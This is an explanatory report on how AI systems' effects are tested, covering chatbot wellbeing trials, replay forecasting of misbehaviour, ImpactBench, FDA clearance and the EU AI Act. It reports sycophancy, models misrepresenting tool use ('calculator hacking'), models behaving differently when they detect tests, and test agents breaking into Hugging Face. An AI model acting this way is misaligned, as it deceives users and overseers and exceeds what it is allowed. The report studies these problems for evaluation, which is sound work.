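Expert testers gave the only warning, but its value is easier to see in hindsight. To decide how much weight such doubts deserve, OpenAI would need to know how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. The company has since promised to add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and block a launch over bad model behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction more heavily.

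### What OpenAI learned from conversations and a four-week trial

A month before the update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of how ChatGPT affects people emotionally. One of them, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. A language model first checked each conversation for five broad themes, including loneliness and possible dependence. If it found one, it looked for related details, such as whether the chatbot had used a pet name. The researchers kept only the model's labels.

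A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, a pattern that an average over all users would hide. Phang and colleagues also surveyed 4,076 users, and the answers broadly agreed with the labels. The method covered only English, the model could mislabel a conversation, and long conversations gave it more chances to raise a false alarm. The labels describe what people and the chatbot wrote or said, so they can't show whether the conversations made anyone lonelier.

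The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was a randomised trial that followed 981 people for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The participants had 31,857 conversations, or a little over one a day each. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

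They found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these. With about 327 people for each form of chatbot, a comparison between two forms would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.15 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's starting levels. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another.) The trial could therefore have missed a small effect.

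People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may harm people, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers assigned the kind of chatbot and not the amount of use. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it.

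Phang and colleagues reported that voice users had better wellbeing than text users with similar total usage. This is weaker evidence than comparing the whole groups, because voice may itself have changed how long people used the chatbot, and people who talk to it for an hour may differ from those who type for an hour.

### Warm and cold versions of the same model

In December 2025, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues published a larger trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, made five versions of one model, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and acted eager for friendship. They did this by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern,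 called a steering vector, in the model's internal activity. Users can't easily override this by asking the model to behave differently. The team also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, that lead had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings from single conversations, which developers often use in training, therefore overstate how much people will like a warm model later. If flattery works the same way, a longer A/B test of what users liked would have reduced the April update's apparent advantage without reversing it.

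People also grew more attached to the warm versions. Their sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher, and their interest in future AI companionship rose by nearly as much. Their wellbeing hardly differed. The estimated effect of warmth was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Those intervals rule out all but small effects over four weeks. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

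Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they liked the AI less over time but were increasingly sad to leave it. That percentage is not alarming by itself, since about a quarter of people would have fallen into this group if both ratings had drifted up or down at random. The comparison between versions is more informative. It suggests one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, although the researchers tested only for an increase, which makes statistical significance easier to reach.

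Everyone in the trial used an AI, so the researchers used 1,506 people who had only one conversation as a baseline. Because they didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, the finding that four weeks of use brought no clear benefit is less reliable than the comparison of warm and cold versions. Participants used the AI for ten minutes a day, so the trial also reveals little about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

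Other results depend on the product and what it is compared with. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of Flourish, an app designed to improve wellbeing. Loneliness fell over a university semester in both groups, but faster in the group with the app. Without a control group, researchers would have credited the app with the whole fall. In a student trial reported by 404 Media, researchers compared using a chatbot with texting a stranger. That comparison is useful if chatbots take up time people would otherwise spend with each other.

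Evidence on longer use is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, to lower wellbeing and less human contact. The study began with 1,182 users, but only 439 answered again about a year later, and those who dropped out may have fared differently from those who stayed. Participants also weren't assigned to use the service, so using it may not have caused these outcomes.

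### Replaying old conversations to a new model

A company that has to decide on a release next week can't wait for a year-long study. OpenAI now also tests new models on conversations that users had with older ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). They remove identifying details from a recorded conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use.

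Let *X* be the new model, *Y* the old one, and *h* the conversation up to the cut. The forecast is

P( *X* misbehaves in reply to *h* ), with *h* drawn from conversations with *Y*.

The actual rate after release has the same form, but with *h* drawn from conversations with *X*. The two rates can differ because people may use a new model for different things or respond differently to what it writes. Like a sepsis alarm, a model in use affects the cases it later receives.

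In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations and forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They fixed the forecasts before looking at the actual rates, but they had improved the method after the model's release. Across this and earlier GPT-5 models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replay method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in seven of them.

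Replay did less well against a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better overall. Its advantage was in the larger changes, where it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. Larger changes matter most for a release decision, but a developer doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the live product. They estimate that, with a perfect copy of the live product, every forecast would have been within a factor of about 2.5 of the actual rate.

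Replay can also reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, which was fairly common and which the researchers already knew about.

The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, a failure that occurs in one in a million conversations will happen about 500 times a week. Developers still need to search deliberately for rare, serious failures.

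Replay has the same problem as Waymo's recorded traffic, where the car behind does not brake. The user's earlier messages are fixed, and the test ends before the user can respond to the new model. The researchers found no clear improvement when they simulated further messages, but most of their 20 categories can be seen in a single reply. Flattery can be too, so replay might have caught the April fault if someone had graded the replies for it. But replay could not show whether a user came to depend on the praise over several weeks.

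AI agents that use tools are harder to replay, because they may change files or contact other computers. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. Even a supposedly isolated test can have real effects. METR reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that July.

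Outside researchers usually can't see private conversations. OpenAI tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check, but it would miss any uses people have found since 2024.

### When a model recognises a test

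Evaluation awareness means that a model detects it is being tested. It may then behave differently from how it would in real use, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. A model may also look less safe than it is, because it detects a staged scenario and misbehaves in the way the scenario seems designed to elicit.

Developers look for evaluation awareness in the text a model writes while working out an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the models did not always put into words. For the earlier Mythos Preview, Anthropic also measured unspoken awareness from the model's internal activity and tried suppressing it.

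Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real conversations, replayed ones and ordinary tests. They also had a separate copy of the model judge whether each conversation came from a test:

| | Real use | Replay | Tests for misbehaviour | Tests of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | almost 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions a test of the model's conduct | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
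| Reasoning considers how someone will check or grade the work | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The first row shows that the model could recognise a test when asked, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions, but not that it considered this while working. The other rows come closer to showing that it did. In the tests for misbehaviour, the researchers more often judged that thoughts about being tested had affected the model's behaviour.

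Replay largely removes the obvious signs of a test because real people wrote the messages. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation and might detect that the earlier replies are not its own. Similar rates of suspicion also don't prove that a model is unable to distinguish replay from real use.

A direct check on coding agents was more reassuring. GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. With the most realistic imitation of the tools, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the simplest imitation, it did so only 11.6% of the time. These results suggest that replay can greatly reduce evaluation awareness for common requests, but not for rare dangers. Real conversations seldom include these dangers, so developers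 have to stage them, which makes the tests easier to recognise.

### ImpactBench and effects on people

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), scores models on behaviours that experts think help or harm people. It uses 809 criteria taken from 26 benchmarks. Some criteria describe good behaviour, such as encouraging a student to reason independently, and others describe bad behaviour, such as claiming to understand the user better than other people do.

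For each criterion, a language model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user in conversations of up to six exchanges, often trying to make the tested model fail. GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behaviour had occurred. Testing ten models on every scenario produced 48,540 conversations.

The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked for a thesis and an outline, and Claude Sonnet 5 eventually wrote the whole essay. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so the failure rates don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use.

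Some of the criteria are also open to dispute. Outside experts judged that the example conversations tested the criterion adequately in only 20 of 33 assessments. On four criteria that several experts scored, pairs of experts agreed 44% to 73% of the time. The automated judge matched the experts' majority verdict in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, compared with about half expected from guessing.

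That agreement doesn't show whether the judge, Luna, was fair to every company's models. Luna was also one of the ten models being judged, and it and its close relative, GPT-5.6 Terra, got the two highest overall scores. They may be better models, but having another company's model judge the same conversations would help to show whether Luna favours answers like its own.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that they measure chatbots' behaviour, not its effect on people. Researchers could test whether the two are linked by randomly assigning people to models with different scores and comparing how the people fare. But with only ten models, even a correlation of 0.6 between scores and outcomes would fall just short of statistical significance. The models would also differ in many other ways that could affect outcomes, such as speed and accuracy.

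Changing one behaviour within a single model, as Kirk's team did, would be more informative. Their results suggest that a score could predict one outcome and not another. ImpactBench gives models lower scores for claiming feelings. Kirk's warm versions, which simulated emotion among other things, increased attachment but did not measurably change wellbeing over four weeks. Researchers could also score the transcripts of completed trials, but a user's distress may affect how a chatbot replies, so a link between bad replies and poor wellbeing would not prove that the replies were the cause.

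Learning may be the best place to start, because the outcome is easy to measure. Researchers could set the same model to give some students explanations and questions, and others finished answers. A month later, all the students would take a test without AI. If the first group did no better, the learning criteria would need to change, even if a judge could apply them consistently.

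## What regulators and public programmes require

Chatbot developers mostly choose for themselves which tests a model must pass before release. Companies usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell medical software in the United States, but they can often get it without a trial that measures what happens to patients.

### Clearance by comparison with an older device

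The usual route is 510(k) clearance, in which the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010) explains that the two devices must have the same intended use. The new device must also have either the same technology as the predicate or a different technology that raises no new questions of safety and effectiveness.

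The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes the 510(k) standard as comparative. Premarket approval, the route for the riskiest devices, requires a company to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with no predicate. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 of the 691 AI devices cleared by 2023 (96.7%) took the 510(k) route, and only three went through premarket approval.

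Suppose a second company builds a rival to a program already on sale that marks possible bleeding on brain scans. The company can run its program on a few hundred stored scans and show that it finds bleeding about as often as the first, with about as many false alarms. This is a sensible shortcut if someone has shown that the first program helps patients. If nobody has, the comparison doesn't show that the second program helps them either, and a third company can still use the second program as its predicate.

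The FDA can ask for clinical data, and it has drafted guidance on when a 510(k) application may need them. But these data may show only how accurate a device is on old images. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of applications reported an analysis of existing clinical data and 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial. The other 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an earlier device, called the predicate.

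### The count of 1,357 devices

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. Of these, 12 had results on the trial register and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three devices (0.2% of the total) had a trial whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. The main outcome was accuracy or another indirect measure for 28 of the others, and a process measure for the remaining three.

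To find the trials, a program searched the FDA's public summaries of the devices for registration numbers from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial register. Reviewers checked the matches, read the register entries and looked for publications that cited the same numbers.

This method can easily miss a trial that began after clearance, because the summary is part of the company's original application. It could also miss a study like MASAI, which Swedish researchers ran for their own screening programme. Some summaries were not available in full, and companies may have unpublished studies. The team also searched a database of medical papers for device names with words such as "mortality", but all three outcome trials in the final count were among the 34.

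An earlier count found far more testing. MedTech Dive reports that, of 292 devices with validation data, 148 had been tested prospectively and 22 in randomised trials. That count included any test in patient care or on data collected after a study began, even if the test couldn't be traced to a register. Abulibdeh and colleagues call their 34 trials prospective, but their breakdown lists four as retrospective.

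The new count is therefore good evidence that the FDA's public summaries seldom lead readers to an outcome trial, but weaker evidence that only three devices have had one. Even if thirty had, that would be about 2% of the devices.

The other 98% did not necessarily need such a trial. Software that measures organ volume, for example, may only save a radiologist time. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not sort all the devices by risk or by how much they do without a doctor, and they had no comparison group of devices without AI. Their count therefore can't show how many risky devices lack evidence, or whether AI devices lack it more often than other medical technology does.

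### Real-world testing and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone software for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 60 allows companies to test stand-alone high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 extended this permission to medical devices and several other kinds of product. National governments may also allow such tests for another group of products, including machinery.

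A company running such a test needs a written plan and, in general, participants' informed consent. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted. They must also be told how to ask for the AI's prediction or decision to be reversed or disregarded, according to the Act's text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Inspectors can make unannounced visits.

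These safeguards are reasonable, but they can affect the results. People who agree to let software assess their job application may differ from those who refuse. If many of the applicants the software rejects have that decision reversed, the test will also show little about how rejection would have affected them.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows field tests but does not require them. The Act's main requirements concern matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, so a company can meet them without showing that people fare better with its system. The Act leaves in place separate EU rules on clinical evidence for medical devices.

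After sale, Article 72 requires the company to monitor a high-risk system according to a written plan. Many of the dates have moved:

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Permission to test in real-world conditions | Applies from 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission guidance on monitoring plans, with a template | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| Main requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
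| Main requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |

According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 72, on monitoring, applies from that date, but the rules that define a high-risk system apply only from later dates. Companies will therefore probably not have to monitor their systems under the Act before December 2027.

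Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An unchanged hiring system sold in 2026 could stay outside the monitoring rules indefinitely. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of 950 AI medical devices in the United States that linked 6% of them to recalls, with nearly half of the recalls coming within a year of clearance. If AI products in Europe follow a similar pattern, many faults will appear before the rules take effect.

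### Thirteen evaluations in the National Health Service

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) paid for field evaluations. Its AI in Health and Care Award ran from 2020 to 2024 and allocated more than £100 million across four phases. Phase 1 covered design and feasibility, phase 2 further development and clinical validation, and phase 3 the first use in live care. In phase 4, several sites used each product while an independent team evaluated it. Thirteen products from the first two rounds reached this phase, including software for mammograms, stroke scans and appointment requests.

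NHS England published the lessons, based mainly on interviews and documents from early 2023. Only four of the 13 evaluations had interim results by then, so the lessons are mostly about planning. All 13 evaluations covered whether the product made economic sense, but only seven covered its effect on patient outcomes.

Two of the 13 were planned as randomised trials. Most of the others compared results before and after a site introduced the software, and some added a similar site without it. It was often too late to randomise, because the NHS hired the evaluators after it had chosen the projects, when companies had already settled where and how to install their products. Some hospitals were already using the software and did not want to give it up.

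In an interim report on stroke software, evaluators found that more patients were having a procedure to remove clots from the brain. Because the comparison was weak, they couldn't tell whether this was due to the AI or part of a national rise. The product also let doctors view scans remotely, which could have sped up treatment without any AI. The evaluators used interviews to separate the AI from the remote viewing, and planned to compare some of the 34 sites with matched hospitals that did not have the product.

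Another team planned to compare four hospitals that used an AI tool for chest images with four that did not. It recruited only two hospitals, which sent fewer images than expected, and clinicians were not using the results in patient care. The team instead compared the AI's output with past clinical decisions and asked 60 clinicians how they would use it, which turned the field evaluation into an in silico test with a survey. The team still learned that clinicians weren't using the tool, which matters to any hospital thinking of buying it, and spent some of the money it had saved on finding out why.

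NHS England recommends allowing at least two years for an evaluation at several sites. Teams need months beforehand to record how each hospital works, and more months for staff to get used to the software. Independent checks were also worthwhile because some found accuracy figures that differed from the company's.

### What researchers have to disclose

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should include when they publish a study, so that readers can judge it. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers early, small studies of decision support in live care. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, reproduce the full list. Among other things, researchers should report

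- the version of the system, its input data, and how it handled missing or poor data;
- who used it, how the researchers recruited and trained them, and how quickly they learned;
- how often users disagreed with the system, and why;
- errors, malfunctions and any harm to patients;
- every change to the system during the study, and whether results changed afterwards.

CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items to CONSORT, the general guideline for reporting randomised trials. Researchers have to state the version of the algorithm, how they selected its input data and dealt with poor-quality data, and what expertise its users needed. They also have to explain how its output contributed to decisions, report any analysis of its errors, and say whether others can access the system or its code. DECIDE-AI requires more detail about how people learn and use the system, because an early study should find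 problems with either before a large trial begins.

Both guidelines would help readers with cases like those described earlier. A hospital that knew which image format a kidney algorithm expected could check its own files. A report on AI Consult that left out the coaching would give buyers the wrong idea of what the software does by itself. But a reporting guideline can't make anyone run a study or choose a meaningful outcome, so a trial that measures only the length of doctors' notes could still follow CONSORT-AI in full.

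Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues checked 19 studies of AI for glaucoma, an eye disease, against the DECIDE-AI guideline. On average the studies reported 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of those specific to AI, and none mentioned the guideline. The low figure is partly unfair to the researchers, because nine of the studies came out before DECIDE-AI did. The reviewers also counted a study as an early clinical evaluation if its patients had given informed consent, so some of the 19 may have tested only accuracy, with no clinicians using the output and therefore no disagreements between users and the AI to report.

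### ARIA and FRAME

General-purpose systems such as chatbots have no equivalent of a device clearance or an NHS award, but two American projects have tried to organise tests with people. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, launched one of them, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), in 2024. Its testers check what an application can do, try to make it misbehave (red teaming), and have ordinary people use it for set tasks. The pilot's tasks included planning meals and discussing television programmes without giving away the plot.

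Running all three tests on the same application shows which faults appear only when ordinary people use it. The pilot was mainly a trial of the methods, though, and it was still a scenario study because people did set tasks. Its results are not evidence of how such applications affect people's lives.

Reva Schwartz, who led ARIA, later co-wrote the plan for the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that organisations now choose between benchmarks, which leave out users, and local pilots, whose results are hard to compare. They want to measure "user entropy", their term for the varied ways people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt a tool to their needs.

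FRAME's "testing sandbox" would give large panels of remote participants tasks to do with commercial AI systems and ask them how they used, adapted or abandoned the tools. A "metrics hub" would turn these records into regular indicators of usefulness, difficulty and resilience. An employer could then see whether a tool tends to create extra checking and rework, which an accuracy score doesn't show.

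FRAME does not seem to have published any trial results yet. Its participants would do substitute tasks when the real ones are too risky, so someone will have to check whether the indicators predict what happens in actual workplaces. Sponsors would also lead and pay for the tests, so the indicators will be more credible if FRAME commits to publishing them whatever they show.

### Whether trials suit software that changes

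Abulibdeh and colleagues want patient outcomes tested before medical AI comes into wide use, and they propose three stages of testing. Before clearance, a company would test its device on varied stored data and report results for different patient groups. Around the time of clearance, it would study safety and usability in live care with at least 500 patients. After clearance, it would have to run a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients, measuring an outcome that matters to them.

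The best reason to test early is that a fair comparison becomes harder once a product is in wide use. American clinics had used computer-aided detection for mammograms for years before large studies found no benefit. Some NHS hospitals would not give up software they already had, and many programmers now refuse to work without AI. Once insurers pay for a cleared device, its maker also has little reason to risk a disappointing trial.

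However, the proposed trials are probably too small. Suppose 5% of patients die under usual care. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if the device cut the death rate nearly in half, to about 2.6%. Few devices will do that, and detecting differences between subgroups of patients would take even more people. If regulators required trials of this size, many useful devices would appear to make no difference.

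Others argue that trials designed for drugs don't suit software. Unlike a drug, an algorithm may be updated several times during a trial, and hospitals may no longer be able to buy the tested version when the results come out. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) calls conventional randomised trials "ill-suited" to clinical AI because they are slow, fixed and unable to accommodate a changing algorithm. NHS England similarly prefers before-and-after studies, partly because they allow rapid updates.

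Developers can update software during a randomised trial. In Penda's first study, they made AI Consult faster and rewrote some of its instructions while clinicians were using it. Such a trial measures the effect of having the product as it develops, which may be what a buyer wants to know. A before-and-after study also allows updates, but it can't separate their effect from a national trend, as the stroke evaluation found. Results for an old version remain useful if the new one does at least as well on the same stored cases and staff use it in the same way. A version that sounds twice as many alarms would need a new test with staff.

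Fosset and colleagues favour adaptive trials, in which researchers can change the trial as results arrive, under rules they set beforehand. They might drop a version of the AI that is doing badly or add a new one. This saves time, but it can produce misleading results. Suppose 10% of patients die without AI in the first year of a trial and 8% in the second, because care has improved. A version added in the second year also has a death rate of 8%. It seems to save lives when compared with all the patients who went without AI, but has no effect when compared with those from the same year. Researchers therefore need to keep enrolling a comparison group for as long as they add versions.

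Frequent checks also raise the risk of a false positive. If researchers analyse the data five times and use the ordinary 5% threshold each time, a system with no effect has about a 14% chance of showing a "significant" one at least once. Adaptive trials need stricter thresholds to limit this risk.

Simulation is another proposed answer. Dorosan and colleagues argue that it is hard for trials to provide continuous evaluation, cover the variety of real hospitals, and follow effects through a whole health system at a reasonable cost. A simulated clinic can address all three, but the figures for how often nurses respond and how much a response helps have to come from real wards, so simulation can help design a trial but can't replace it.

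The two sides are closer than they sound, and one researcher, Leo Anthony Celi, is an author of both papers. Abulibdeh and colleagues would run their large outcome trial after clearance, and they accept that software will change. They suggest starting from the FDA's Predetermined Change Control Plan, which lets a company get certain future updates authorised in advance. Fosset and colleagues still want trials that estimate the effect on patients. They distinguish these trials from monitoring the algorithm's performance and from tracking whether an initial benefit seems to last, and they propose rules for when a warning from either kind of monitoring should lead to a new trial.

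The main remaining disagreement is over how many people should use a system before there is evidence of its effect. Releasing it in stages can limit that number, but monitoring alone won't supply the evidence. An alarm can seem to lose accuracy when staff prevent the events it predicts, and patients' results may change for other reasons. If a health service can install software at only a few hospitals a month anyway, it can choose their order at random, as in the South Korean trial of a cardiac arrest alarm. This adds little to the cost. Some NHS project teams rejected the idea because they did not want to delay installation, which is a good reason only if earlier trials have shown that the software helps, rather than just that it is accurate on stored scans.
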